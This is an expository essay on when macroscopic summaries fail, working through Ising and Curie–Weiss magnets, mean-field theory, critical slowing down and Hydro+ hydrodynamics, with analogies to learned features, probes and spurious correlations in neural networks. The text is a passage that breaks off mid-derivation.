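# When coarse-grained descriptions fail: critical points in physics and the features neural networks learn

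## Macro-variables, phases and learned features

A coarse-grained description replaces many fine details with a few summary quantities, which physicists call macro-variables and use on their own to make predictions. Much of physics consists of such descriptions. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can calculate how hard it pushes on a piston from its temperature and density alone. The usual macro-variables stop predicting well under some conditions, above all near the critical points of magnets and fluids.

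Neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, raise a similar problem. A large network computes a huge number of internal values for every input, and researchers try to understand it through a much smaller set of quantities that track recognizable things, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a photograph. Those quantities are also summaries, and some of them fail when the data change. Checking whether physics already explains these failures requires some vocabulary from each field.

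### When a summary is good enough

X denotes the complete microscopic state of a system, which for a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule. A summary Z is any set of macro-variables computed from X. It groups microscopic states, with two states in the same group when every macro-variable in Z has the same value in both. Palessandro (2026) points out in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* that different prediction problems call for different groupings, so we have to choose the quantity to predict, Y, before judging Z.

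Z is then a good coarse-grained description for Y if somebody who already has Z would gain almost nothing from seeing X as well. In symbols:

I(X; Y | Z) ≈ 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information. Ordinary mutual information, I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. The conditional version measures how much learning X *still* reduces it for someone who knows Z. When it is exactly zero, the forecast from the summary and the forecast from the full microscopic state are the same probability distribution. And because Z is itself computed from X, the quantity has a simple reading as a loss:

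I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y)

That is everything the details reveal about Y, minus what survives in the summary.

The same summary Z can keep all of the information X has about Y or none of it, depending on the choice of Y. For example, let X be the results of two fair coin tosses and Z the first result. If Y is also the first result, Z keeps everything X tells us about Y, and the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero. If Y is whether the two tosses match, Z gives no information about Y but X determines it, so the conditional mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a binary Y.

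For a gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature pass the test, as expected. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use them as their example of variables whose present values predict their own future as well as anything could. When a shock wave passes through the gas, however, the gas's overall density is no longer enough to predict the pressure on the far wall a moment later. That prediction requires a map of local densities, which is the level of description that fluid dynamics uses.

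Physicists often take Y to be the future of the summary itself. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, calls the resulting condition information closure, meaning that the full microscopic past predicts the future of Z, over any horizon, no better than the past of Z does. Closure alone is easy to achieve. Shalizi and Moore note that one could put every possible state into a single box and predict perfectly that the system will still be in that box tomorrow. This is another reason to fix a Y that somebody cares about. Exact zeros are also rare outside idealized models, so *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) works with "defects" that a usable coarse-graining must keep small. How small depends on the error one can tolerate in Y.

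A natural latent is a related kind of summary. Given its value, the parts of a system are nearly independent, and one can estimate that value from any one of several parts.

### The Ising model

A simplified model of a magnet is the standard example of a coarse-grained description that works and then fails. The German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920 to explain why magnets lose their magnetism when heated. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science*, Lenz's student Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version and found that it never stays magnetized, and he and Lenz wrongly concluded that a two-dimensional version would behave the same way. Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional version, published in 1944, showed that it does have a phase transition.

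The two-dimensional model is a square grid. Each site i carries a spin sᵢ that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and a whole arrangement of spins has energy

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − B Σ sᵢ

The first sum runs over neighboring pairs and the second over single sites. J is the strength of the coupling between neighbors, and B is an external magnetic field. When J is positive, each aligned pair of neighbors lowers the energy by J and each opposed pair raises it by J. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, an arrangement occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). This is the Boltzmann distribution, and the rest of the model's behavior follows from it.

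With J = 1, B = 0 and all spins up, flipping one spin misaligns four pairs of neighbors and raises the energy by 8 units. The flipped arrangement is about 3,000 times less likely than the aligned one at T = 1, but only five times less likely at T = 5. However, only two of the 2^N possible arrangements of N spins are fully aligned, and nearly all the others look random. The energy difference dominates at low temperature, and the number of arrangements dominates at high temperature.

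The natural macro-variable is the magnetization, m = (1/N) Σ sᵢ, which is the average spin. Temperature and field are the control parameters, the quantities that someone sets from outside. With no field, a cold grid is in the ordered phase, where m is well away from zero, either positive or negative, and a hot grid is in the disordered phase, where m is zero. A phase is a range of control-parameter settings within which large-scale behavior varies smoothly and keeps its character. A macro-variable that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other, as m is here, is called an order parameter.

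The boundary lies at the critical temperature T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in units of the coupling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Critical behavior of the two-dimensional Ising model* gives this value along with an exact formula for the magnetization below it:

m = (1 − sinh⁻⁴(2J/T))^(1/8)

Because the exponent is only 1/8, the magnetization drops steeply just below T_c. It is 0.91 at T = 2, 0.78 at T = 2.2, and still about 0.61 at T = 2.26, which is less than half a percent below T_c. It then falls to zero at T_c.

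Strictly, a finite magnet has no sharp transition. The probabilities of a finite grid come from a finite sum of smooth functions, so every average varies smoothly with temperature. University of Cambridge's *From Spins to Fields* adds that on a finite grid with no field, the average magnetization is zero at every temperature, because each arrangement has a counterpart with opposite magnetization and the same energy. Physicists get round this by letting the grid grow without limit before switching the field off. A real sample has something like 10²³ atoms and changes so abruptly that the difference from a truly sharp transition hardly matters, but it may matter a great deal for anything much smaller.

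### Jumps and continuous changes

Heating the grid through T_c with no field gives a continuous transition, because the magnetization falls steeply to zero without jumping. The same model also has a first-order transition, in which the order parameter, here the magnetization, is discontinuous. At a temperature of 2, the magnetization jumps from −0.91 to +0.91 as the field increases through zero.

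Such jumps occur at every temperature below T_c. On a chart of temperature against field, they form a line that ends at the critical point, where T = T_c and B = 0. Beyond that end, the system can go from "mostly up" to "mostly down" without a transition. Water behaves similarly. Boiling in a kettle is a first-order jump in density, but a path around water's critical point leads from liquid to vapor without a jump. The kind of transition therefore depends on the path through the control parameters as well as on the material.

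### How far a fluctuation reaches

An average such as m contains nothing about how the spins are arranged in space. The correlation function supplies part of that. For two spins a distance r apart it is

G(r) = ⟨s₀sᵣ⟩ − ⟨s⟩²

where the angle brackets mean an average over the Boltzmann distribution. The subtraction is there because, in a magnetized grid, two distant spins usually agree simply because most spins point the same way. G(r) counts only the departures from the average that the two places share.

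Away from the critical point, G(r) falls off at large distances roughly as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length. The University of Cambridge's *My First Path Integral* describes ξ as an upper limit on the size of the patches in which the magnetization is slightly above or below average. In simulated snapshots, such as those in the course notes *The Ising model*, the typical size of an island of aligned spins is a measure of ξ.

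As the temperature approaches T_c with no field, the correlation length ξ grows in proportion to 1/|T − T_c|. In an infinite grid it diverges at T_c, which defines a critical point. Exactly at T_c, G(r) loses its exponential cutoff and shrinks only as r^(−1/4), so correlations fall by half when the distance grows sixteenfold, and islands of every size coexist. At a first-order transition, by contrast, the correlation length generally stays finite.

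An average summarizes a region well when the region is much larger than the correlation length ξ. Such a region contains many nearly independent patches, whose fluctuations largely cancel in the average. In the critical regime, where ξ is comparable to the size of the region, the fluctuations no longer cancel and the average is a poor summary.

One more quantity connects these hidden patterns to something measurable from outside. The physical susceptibility, χ = ∂m/∂B, is the change in magnetization per unit of applied field, for a very small field. University of Cambridge's *Critical Phenomena* derives an identity that, for the grid, reads

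χ = (1/T) Σ G(r)

with the sum running over the positions of all spins relative to a chosen one. A magnet responds strongly to a weak field exactly when its spins fluctuate together over long distances. In the two-dimensional model the physical susceptibility diverges as |T − T_c|^(−7/4), so halving the distance to T_c multiplies it by about 3.4. An experimenter can find out that the correlations are spreading without looking at a single spin.

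### Features inside a network

A Hopfield network is a model of memory that closely resembles a magnet. Its two-valued units are much like spins, every unit is connected to every other, and the network settles toward the patterns it has stored. Rosas shows that the overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern, which are essentially magnetizations, satisfy information closure, up to a small term that vanishes as the network grows. The overlaps alone determine the probability that the network retrieves each pattern. Rosas also simulated networks of 20 × 20 units that stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Summaries derived from the symmetries of the problem predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than arbitrary summaries with the same number of possible values predicted theirs.

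Here, however, the designer set the connections with a formula and could derive the right summaries from it. Nobody can do that for a modern network, because its connections are learned from data. An input passes through layers of units, or neurons, whose values are called activations. A learned feature is a quantity that is computed from the activations and tracks some property of the input. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that features in language models are more plausibly patterns across many neurons than single neurons, and that one neuron may take part in several unrelated features. Researchers therefore need tools to find features.

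A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to distinguish inputs that have some property from inputs that do not. It is usually a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder, but it requires knowing beforehand which property to look for, while a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has more entries than the activations have dimensions. Training penalizes the use of many entries at once, in the hope that each entry will correspond to one recognizable property.

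Finding a feature with either tool does not show that the network *uses* it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes linear probes as useful clues but not explanations, and pairs observation with interventions that remove or alter the candidate feature to test whether the output changes as predicted.

The test for a good summary also applies to learned features, with little adjustment. X is now the input, Z is the value of the feature, and Y is whatever one wants to predict, such as the correct label. But I(X; Y | Z) is an average over a probability distribution, which for a trained network is the distribution of the data. If the data the network is used on differs from its training data, which is called a distribution shift, a feature can pass the test before the shift and fail it afterwards, even though the network has not changed.

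The best-known illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose to see whether people would notice, though people often retell the story as an accident. At first, 10 of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning said they trusted it. After they saw which parts of each image drove the predictions, 3 did.

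In the 20 training photographs, snow determines the label, so the conditional mutual information between the label and the rest of the image, given snow, is zero. If wolves and huskies were equally common in a new set of photographs and equally likely to stand in snow, snow would carry no information about the species, the animal's shape would carry all of it, and the conditional mutual information would rise to one bit. The snow detector would still detect snow perfectly well, but the link between snow and wolves, which existed in the training photographs and not in the network, would no longer hold.

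The same paper gives a less contrived example. A classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% on pages from religious and atheist websites, where guessing would score 50%. It had relied on features such as author names and message headers, which was not apparent from its accuracy on the held-out posts. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that learned quantities in physics face the same difficulty, because one may predict every observed case while tracking something that only happened to correlate with the target.

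A magnet near T_c and a snow detector away from snow can both fail the same test, but the resemblance is thin so far. The magnet fails because its internal fluctuations have grown as large as the region being summarized, whereas the detector fails only because the husky pictures were taken in a different place. The remaining questions are when a learned feature should be expected to fail the way macro-variables do, and whether anything inside the model would show it, as the susceptibility does in a magnet.

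## Why averages stop predicting at a critical point

An average is reliable when it combines many independent contributions. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 spins provides enough of them at most temperatures, but close to the critical point all million spins may amount to only one independent contribution.

### Counting independent blocks

If the spins behaved like a million independent fair coin tosses, the magnetization per spin, m, would typically differ from zero by 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. This follows from the central limit theorem, by which the average of n independent contributions has an approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose width shrinks as 1/√n.

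Spins in a magnet depend on their neighbors, but above the critical temperature this dependence extends only about as far as the correlation length ξ. *Generalization of the Central Limit Theorem to Critical Systems* (Sahu, Delamotte and Rançon, 2024) describes the usual picture, in which the spins form independent clusters of size ξ, with strong correlations inside each cluster. A grid of side L then holds about (L/ξ)² clusters, and the central limit theorem applies to these clusters rather than to individual spins. The distribution of m is therefore still Gaussian, but wider than it would be if the spins were independent.

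For the square grid above T_c, there is an exact formula for ξ along a row, which *Large-order aspects of the delta-expansion in low-dimensional Ising models* (2014) uses as a test case. With K = J/T, it reads

1/ξ = ln coth K − 2K

With J = 1 and L = 1,000, the numbers come out as follows.

| Temperature | Correlation length ξ | Independent blocks | Typical size of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | about 219,000 | 0.0034 |
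| 2.3 | 42 | about 560 | 0.043 |
| T_c ≈ 2.269 | limited only by the grid | about 1 | 0.44 |

The last column does not rely on the block picture. Above T_c the average of m is zero, so its variance is the average of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs of sites, which equals Σ G(r)/N, or Tχ/N, where χ is the physical susceptibility. Orrick, Nickel and colleagues give a series for Σ G(r) in *The susceptibility of the square lattice Ising model*, and its first term is accurate to within about 1%. The sum is 11.6 at T = 3 and about 1,820 at T = 2.3, so m fluctuates as much as an average of about 86,000 independent spins at T = 3 and about 550 at T = 2.3. The block counts agree with these figures to within a factor of three, which is close enough for the argument.

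At T_c, averaging the r^(−1/4) correlations over all pairs in the grid gives m a variance proportional to L^(−1/4), so a typical m is proportional to L^(−1/8). Fytas, Martín-Mayor and colleagues (2026) measured the constant for typical m as 1.045 on grids whose opposite edges join up, in *Hidden universality of rare fluctuations and a central-limit structure at criticality*. A typical m is therefore 0.44 for L = 1,000, about 130 times the value at T = 3.

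Enlarging the grid barely reduces the fluctuations in m at T_c. Away from T_c, doubling the side halves them, but at T_c halving them requires a side 256 times as long. For m to be as steady at T_c as it is at T = 3 on the 1,000 × 1,000 grid, the grid would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ sites on each side, which would span 24 million kilometres if the sites were atoms 0.3 nanometres apart.

The distribution of m also loses its Gaussian shape. Sahu and colleagues show that near the critical point there is a different distribution for each value of L/ξ, some with one peak and others with two. Fytas and colleagues confirmed a very steep law for large fluctuations exactly at T_c, using simulations that reached probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰. The main factor in the probability is e^(−0.053|u|¹⁶), where u is m divided by its typical size. At u = 1.5 that factor is already below 10⁻¹⁵, while the factor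 for a Gaussian of the same width is about 0.3. So m varies over a broad range but almost never goes beyond it. Error bars that assume independent spins are far too narrow, and a Gaussian with the correct width greatly overstates the chance of extreme values.

Two predictions therefore fail at T_c. At T = 3, the temperature and the field determine m to within a few thousandths, but at T_c with no field, m could as easily be +0.4 as −0.4. Even once m is measured, it predicts the average in any particular part of the grid poorly. Summing G(r) over a corner of 100 × 100 spins shows that the corner's average typically differs from that of the whole grid by about 0.03 at T = 3 and by about 0.3 at T_c. Bar-Yam (2016), in *Revolution in physics*, likewise says that at a fluid's critical point, the overall average does not represent the density at any particular place or time.

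### An exactly solvable magnet

The block argument is a heuristic, but there is a simpler magnet for which mathematicians can prove the corresponding result. In the Curie–Weiss model there is no grid. Every spin interacts equally with every other, and the energy depends only on the total S = Σ sᵢ = Nm:

E = −S²/(2N)

Researchers also use the Curie-Weiss model to model elections, with voters who lean toward the way everyone else is voting (Kirsch, 2019, *The Curie-Weiss model*).

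Two factors determine how likely a given m is. With β = 1/T, the Boltzmann factor is e^(βNm²/2), which favors alignment. The number of arrangements with that m is roughly proportional to e^(−N(m²/2 + m⁴/12 + …)), which favors balance, since there are far more ways for a million spins to be evenly split than lopsided. Multiplying the two gives

P(m) ∝ exp(−N[(1 − β)m²/2 + m⁴/12 + …])

When β is below 1, the m² term dominates, and m is Gaussian with variance 1/(N(1 − β)). At the critical point, β = 1, the two contributions to the m² term cancel. Only the m⁴ term then keeps m near zero, and it is much flatter there. Substituting m = x/N^(1/4) gives a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/12), which does not depend on N. The total S is therefore of order N^(3/4) instead of the usual N^(1/2). Ellis and Newman proved this in *Limit theorems for sums of dependent random variables occurring in statistical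 mechanics* (1978), and Kirsch gives an elementary proof.

For a million spins, the typical m is 0.0014 at β = 1/2 and 24 times larger, 0.034, at β = 1. Both are far below the 0.44 of the two-dimensional grid, where the total is of order N^(15/16).

Kirsch's formulas give a correlation of only about 0.001 between any two of the million spins at β = 1. But each spin has 999,999 partners, and these small correlations add up to fluctuations that no longer cancel. A researcher who only checked pairs for strong dependence would miss this and conclude that averaging was safe.

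The model also shows that one of the two predictions can fail without the other. Since the energy depends only on m, all arrangements with the same m are equally likely. If the spins update one at a time at random, the current m predicts the future m as well as the full arrangement does, even at β = 1, so the magnetization still satisfies information closure. However, the temperature no longer predicts m. On the grid, m also leaves out the patches, which affect what happens next.

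A Hopfield network that stores a single pattern is the same model if each unit counts as +1 when it agrees with the pattern and −1 when it does not. So the overlap, a macro-variable of a neural network, can fail at a critical point in exactly this way, at least when the connections are set by a formula and the units update with random noise, which acts as temperature.

### Mean-field theory and its wrong exponent

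Before anyone could calculate fluctuations near T_c properly, physicists had a shortcut called mean-field theory, and they still use it widely. It replaces each neighbor of a spin by the overall average m. On the square grid, a spin then feels a pull of 4Jm from its four neighbors. A single spin under a pull h has an average value of tanh(h/T), so with no outside field, consistency requires

m = tanh(4Jm/T)

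For J = 1, this equation has a nonzero solution only below T = 4, but the real grid orders at T = 2.27. For a one-dimensional chain, in which each spin has two neighbors, the same reasoning predicts a transition at T = 2, but the real chain has none. As the University of Rochester's *Fluctuations and the Ginzburg Criterion* notes, mean-field theory is exact when the interactions have infinite range. This is the Curie–Weiss model, in which each spin actually responds to the average of all the others.

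The Soviet physicist Lev Landau put the idea in a more general form. Landau's theory uses a free energy f(m), a function whose lowest point is the most probable m, and assumes that it is smooth enough to expand in powers of m. Up and down are equivalent when there is no field, so only even powers appear:

f(m) = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

with a and b positive. Above T_c the lowest point is m = 0. Below T_c it moves to m² = a(T_c − T)/(2b), so m grows as the square root of the distance to T_c. The exponent is 1/2 whatever the values of a and b, and so the theory predicts the same exponent for every material that it covers.

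Bar-Yam reports a measured exponent of 0.326 at the critical points of both fluids and magnets, whereas mean-field theory predicts 1/2. In two dimensions the exact value is 1/8. One percent below their critical temperatures, the Curie–Weiss magnet has a magnetization of 0.17 and the two-dimensional grid has 0.69. Moving a hundred times closer to T_c divides the magnetization by 10 in mean-field theory, by about 4.5 in a three-dimensional magnet and by only 1.8 in two dimensions.

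The error comes from the patches. A spin in the middle of an "up" patch has neighbors that mostly point up, even if m is zero for the whole grid, so m does not accurately represent their effect on it. Landau's f(m) omits this local variation because it depends only on the overall average. Bar-Yam explains that near the critical point the free energy depends on how local averages vary from place to place, although one still does not need to follow individual atoms. The renormalization group, a method that averages in stages from small scales to large, accounts for that variation and gives the right exponents.

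### How close is too close

Mean-field theory works well enough far from T_c, so a user needs to know where it stops working. *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns* (2014) credits the test to Levanyuk in 1959 and to Vitaly Ginzburg, who reformulated it in 1960. The test, now usually called the Ginzburg criterion, uses the theory's own predictions against it. Take a block of side ξ below T_c, calculate how much its average should fluctuate according to mean-field theory, and compare this with m. In d dimensions the theory is consistent only if

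Tχ/ξᵈ ≪ m²

Let t be the distance to T_c as a fraction of T_c, and R the range of the interaction. Mean-field theory predicts that χ grows as 1/t, that ξ grows as R/√t and that m² shrinks as t. Substituting these and dropping constants gives

t^((4−d)/2) ≫ R^(−d)

Above four dimensions, the exponent on the left is negative, so the condition becomes easier to satisfy as t shrinks, and mean-field exponents hold all the way to T_c. In two and three dimensions, the condition fails once t drops below a threshold called the Ginzburg number, which is proportional to R^(−2) in two dimensions and R^(−6) in three. Doubling the interaction range therefore makes the interval of t where the condition fails 4 times narrower in two dimensions and 64 times narrower in three.

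Simulations support this. *Crossover scaling in two dimensions* varied the interaction range in a two-dimensional magnet and used tR², the combination given by the criterion, to follow the change from Ising behavior near T_c to mean-field behavior farther away. Real materials differ greatly in how far from T_c this change happens. *Monte Carlo simulation of spin models with long-range interactions* points out that simple fluids, liquid mixtures and some magnets have the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model only very close to T_c, and may look like mean-field systems a little farther away.

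Conventional superconductors are an extreme case. *Finite-size and Fluctuation Effects on Phase Transition and Critical Phenomena* (2013) puts the width of their critical interval at about 10⁻¹⁴ of T_c. For a metal that becomes superconducting at 10 kelvin, that is a tenth of a trillionth of a kelvin, so no experiment can detect the breakdown of mean-field theory. In high-temperature superconductors, the corresponding length is much shorter and fluctuations do matter. Whether a mean-field description fails in practice near a critical point therefore also depends on how many partners each unit effectively averages over.

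The Ginzburg test checks whether a theory built on averages gets the exponents right. Even when the theory passes, the average m of a particular sample may be unpredictable at T_c. Mean-field theory gives the right exponents for the Curie–Weiss model at any distance from the critical point, but m fluctuates 24 times as much at β = 1 as at β = 1/2.

### Slow as well as large

Fluctuations near a critical point also last longer, an effect that physicists call critical slowing down. The Curie–Weiss formula already contains the reason. If spins update at random, with one update per spin in each unit of time, then in a large system m changes at the rate

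dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m ≈ −(1 − β)m

for small m. A disturbance dies away over a time of about 1/(1 − β), which is 2 units at β = 0.5 and 100 at β = 0.99. At β = 1 the restoring pull vanishes to first order. What remains is −m³/3, and m creeps back toward zero as √(3/(2t)), where t is now the elapsed time. The flat bottom of the free energy that lets m wander far also gives it very little reason to return.

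The patches on a grid show the same thing. A spin affects only its neighbors, so a change spreads across a patch step by step, much like diffusion, which takes a time proportional to the square of the distance. For single-spin updates, the exponent is a little over 2. As T falls from 3 to 2.3, ξ grows twentyfold and the recovery time grows at least several hundredfold. At T_c on the 1,000 × 1,000 grid, a patch can be as wide as the grid, and recovery takes on the order of a million passes through all the spins, or more.

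Averaging over time therefore runs into the same problem as averaging over space. The notebook *Phase Transitions and Critical Phenomena* explains that averages over regions of space and time are approximately Gaussian when the regions are much larger than the scales over which the system mixes, but those scales diverge at the critical point. If recovery takes a time τ, a recording of length D contains only about D/τ independent observations, just as the grid contains only (L/ξ)² independent blocks. A magnet at its critical point may stay near +0.4 for so long that an observer mistakes this for its settled value.

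Critical slowing down depends on how the system changes as well as on its correlations. Fytas and colleagues needed high precision at T_c on grids with sides of up to 4,096 spins, where ordinary simulations become very inefficient. They substantially reduced the slowing with a cluster algorithm, which updates whole groups of correlated spins together. Both methods produce the same equilibrium distribution, including its large patches. A system that can change a whole patch at once could therefore have long-range correlations and still recover quickly, so slowing down could fail as a warning signal.

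### A range of temperatures

A true divergence requires an infinite system at exactly its critical temperature. In *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) deny that the infinite limit is physically real. They argue that finite systems show a weaker but still striking version of the new behavior, and that this is what occurs in nature.

A grid of side L has only one block left once ξ reaches L, which happens before the temperature reaches T_c. The exact formula gives ξ = 1,000 at T ≈ 2.2705, so the one-block range above T_c is about 0.0013 wide for a 1,000 × 1,000 grid. It is about 0.013 wide for a side of 100 and 0.13 for a side of 10, so the average is unreliable over a wider range in a smaller system. These ranges understate the problem, because keeping at least 100 blocks requires staying roughly ten times farther from T_c.

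Eichelsbacher and Löwe (2009), in *Stein's method for dependent random variables occurring in Statistical Mechanics*, proved the equivalent for the Curie–Weiss model. If β = 1 + γ/√N for some fixed number γ, the density of S/N^(3/4) approaches one proportional to

exp(−x⁴/12 + γx²/2)

For negative γ, slightly above the critical temperature, the distribution has a single hump that looks more Gaussian as γ decreases. For positive γ, it has two peaks, one for each direction of magnetization. The shape changes smoothly through γ = 0. With a million spins, the change takes place over a range of β about a thousandth wide.

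Physicists call this smearing finite-size rounding, and it affects some signals much more than others. In the two-dimensional model, the peak of the heat capacity grows only as the logarithm of the system's width L, according to *Fifty Years of the Exact Solution of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model*. The physical susceptibility at T_c grows as L^(7/4). Increasing the width from 10 to 1,000 roughly triples the logarithm but multiplies L^(7/4) by more than 3,000. Researchers use finite-size scaling to check whether a small system is heading for a true transition, and they could easily miss one if they measured a slowly growing quantity such as the heat capacity.

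How steady an average is depends on the size of the region being summarized, which may be much smaller than the whole system. At T = 2.3, the full grid of 1,000 × 1,000 spins contains about 560 blocks, and its average is fairly steady. A window of 40 × 40 spins within it contains about one block, and its average fluctuates by a few tenths. The same magnet at the same temperature is therefore in the critical regime for someone studying the window but not for someone studying the whole grid.

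## Four different ways a macroscopic description fails

A macroscopic description can fail for reasons other than large fluctuations. A steady average can still predict badly because the description omits another variable or because the system has moved into a phase where different variables matter. The description can also have well-defined variables but no simple law connecting them. Physicists may call all of these failures a "breakdown", but they require different repairs, and only some are associated with critical points.

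### Fluctuations too large to ignore

Sometimes the variables are right, but the law ignores their fluctuations around the average. In the Curie–Weiss magnet at β = 1, for example, the magnetization m satisfies information closure but fluctuates too much to predict from the temperature.

Ordinary fluids have a version of this problem. Hydrodynamics, the standard theory of fluids, describes a fluid using only the densities of conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and particle number. In *Hydro+*, Stephanov and Yin (2017) use the central limit theorem to estimate the effect of fluctuations on a region of width ℓ as roughly (ξ/ℓ)³, where ξ is the correlation length. In a region ten correlation lengths wide, the effect is about one part in a thousand, so neglecting fluctuations is usually safe.

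Leaving out fluctuations is not safe when everything else dies away faster. Consider how long the stress inside a fluid stays correlated with its earlier value. Molecular collisions erase most of the correlation exponentially fast. But conserved quantities can only spread out, and a fluctuation of width ℓ takes a time proportional to ℓ² to do so. After a time t, the surviving fluctuations are those wider than about √t. Putting ℓ ∝ √t into (ξ/ℓ)³ gives a contribution proportional to t^(−3/2), which physicists call a long-time tail. After ten collision times, an exponential has fallen to about 0.00005 of its starting value, but t^(−3/2) has fallen only to about 0.03. Constants aside, nearly all of the late correlation comes from the fluctuations that the averaged equations leave out.

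The repair is to keep the same variables and add random noise to their equations, which gives stochastic hydrodynamics. But the noise makes the results depend strongly on the finest scale in the simulation, and Stephanov and Yin warn that cancelling this dependence is numerically difficult. For a magnet near T_c, the corresponding repair is the renormalization group.

By analogy, a learned feature would fail this way if it tracked the right property but varied so much between similar inputs that its typical value predicted little about any one of them.

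### A missing slow variable

A few macro-variables can predict the future only if everything else adjusts to them quickly. If some omitted quantity adjusts slowly, two systems with the same macro-variables but different histories will behave differently.

Stephanov and Yin analyze the fireball of quarks and gluons that forms when two heavy nuclei collide at high energy. The fireball expands much like a fluid, and experimenters vary the collision energy to search for a critical point of this matter. The fireball is about 10 femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), and its correlation length probably never exceeds 2 or 3 femtometres. That makes (ξ/ℓ)³ at most about 0.03, so hydrodynamics appears to be valid.

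However, this estimate ignores how long the fluctuations last. The slowest ones are patches with slightly too much or too little entropy per baryon (protons and neutrons are baryons), at the same pressure as their surroundings. Such patches even out by heat diffusion. For a patch of width ξ this takes a time

τ ≈ ξ²/D

where the diffusion coefficient D is the heat conductivity divided by the heat capacity. Near the critical point, with exponents rounded to whole numbers, the heat capacity at constant pressure grows as ξ² and the conductivity only as ξ. D therefore shrinks as 1/ξ, and τ grows as ξ³. Doubling the correlation length makes recovery eight times slower: a factor of four comes from the wider patch and a factor of two from the slower diffusion.

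Hydrodynamics works only if each small region reaches equilibrium before the fluid around it changes much. A sound wave of wavelength ℓ changes the fluid over a time proportional to ℓ, so the theory fails once ℓ falls to about ξ³, with lengths measured in a microscopic unit set by the temperature. If ξ is 5 units, it fails at wavelengths of about 125 units. At 150 MeV, a typical temperature for such fireballs, the unit is about 1.3 femtometres. A correlation length of 3 femtometres then puts the limit at roughly 16 femtometres, which is wider than the fireball. The estimate is crude because it drops constants, but it shows that ordinary hydrodynamics can fail well before ξ reaches the size of the system.

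Ordinary hydrodynamics does make some allowance for the delay. When the fluid expands, the equilibrium strength of its fluctuations changes, the actual strength lags behind, and the lag shifts the pressure. The theory represents this shift as a bulk viscosity, a resistance to expansion and compression that grows as ξ³. This works for changes much slower than the relaxation rate Γ, which is 1/τ. For an oscillation of angular frequency ω, in a simplified model with one slow variable, the true contribution to the viscosity is smaller by a factor

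Γ²/(Γ² + ω²)

At ω = 3Γ the factor is one tenth, so ordinary hydrodynamics predicts ten times too much energy loss from this source. It also underestimates the fluid's stiffness, because fluctuations too slow to adjust no longer soften the fluid.

Hydro+ repairs the description by adding the slow quantity to the list of variables. The new variable, φ, measures the strength of the fluctuations at each wavelength and relaxes toward its equilibrium value φ̄ at its own rate. The pressure now follows from an extended entropy, which contains a term for each wavelength proportional to

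ln(φ/φ̄) − φ/φ̄ + 1

This term is zero when φ = φ̄ and negative otherwise, so the entropy is highest when the fluctuations have their equilibrium strength. Stephanov and Yin checked that their equations reproduce the frequency dependence of viscosity and sound speed that the physicist Akira Onuki had derived from a stochastic model.

Noisy equations and Hydro+ lead to similar results here, so neglecting fluctuations and missing a slow variable are not sharply distinct failures. The useful distinction is whether the fluctuations adjust as quickly as the averages change. If they lag, their strength is a separate variable rather than a function of the existing ones. Hydro+ itself fails for changes faster than the relaxation rate of swirling motions of width ξ, which is proportional to 1/ξ². With ξ at 5 units, it handles changes roughly five times faster than ordinary hydrodynamics can.

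*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models track slowly varying context such as topic and speaker. An analogous failure would therefore be a feature that summarizes the current sentence when the next word also depends on who is speaking.

### A change of variables between phases

Density, temperature and flow velocity describe liquid water well enough for most purposes, but they don't predict how ice responds to a push. The stress in a block of ice depends on how far the crystal has been deformed and on the direction of its rows of molecules. Neither quantity is much use in the liquid, where molecules constantly change neighbors. A description that works at +1 °C therefore lacks essential variables at −1 °C, and measuring the old ones more precisely doesn't help.

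A macroscopic description can also fail at a first-order transition such as freezing. At 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, ice and water can coexist in any proportion. Water has a density of 1.00 grams per cubic centimetre and ice 0.92, so a mixture with equal volumes of each averages 0.96, which is the density of neither. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, enough to warm the resulting water by 80 degrees, yet the temperature stays at zero, so a thermometer cannot show how much ice has melted. To fix the description, we can use separate variables for each phase and add the fraction of the material in each.

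Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the density difference between a liquid and its vapor shrinks to zero at the critical point, and so does the latent heat, which is the heat the liquid absorbs as it vaporizes. An average over coexisting phases is therefore most misleading away from the critical point.

The phase may also depend on history. Suppose nearly all the spins in a cold Ising grid point up, and an experimenter applies a weak downward field of strength B. The down phase now has the lower energy, but to reach it the grid must first form an island of down spins. A square island of side ℓ has 4ℓ opposed pairs along its boundary, which cost 2J each, and ℓ² spins that gain 2B each. The energy of the grid changes by

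ΔE = 8Jℓ − 2Bℓ²

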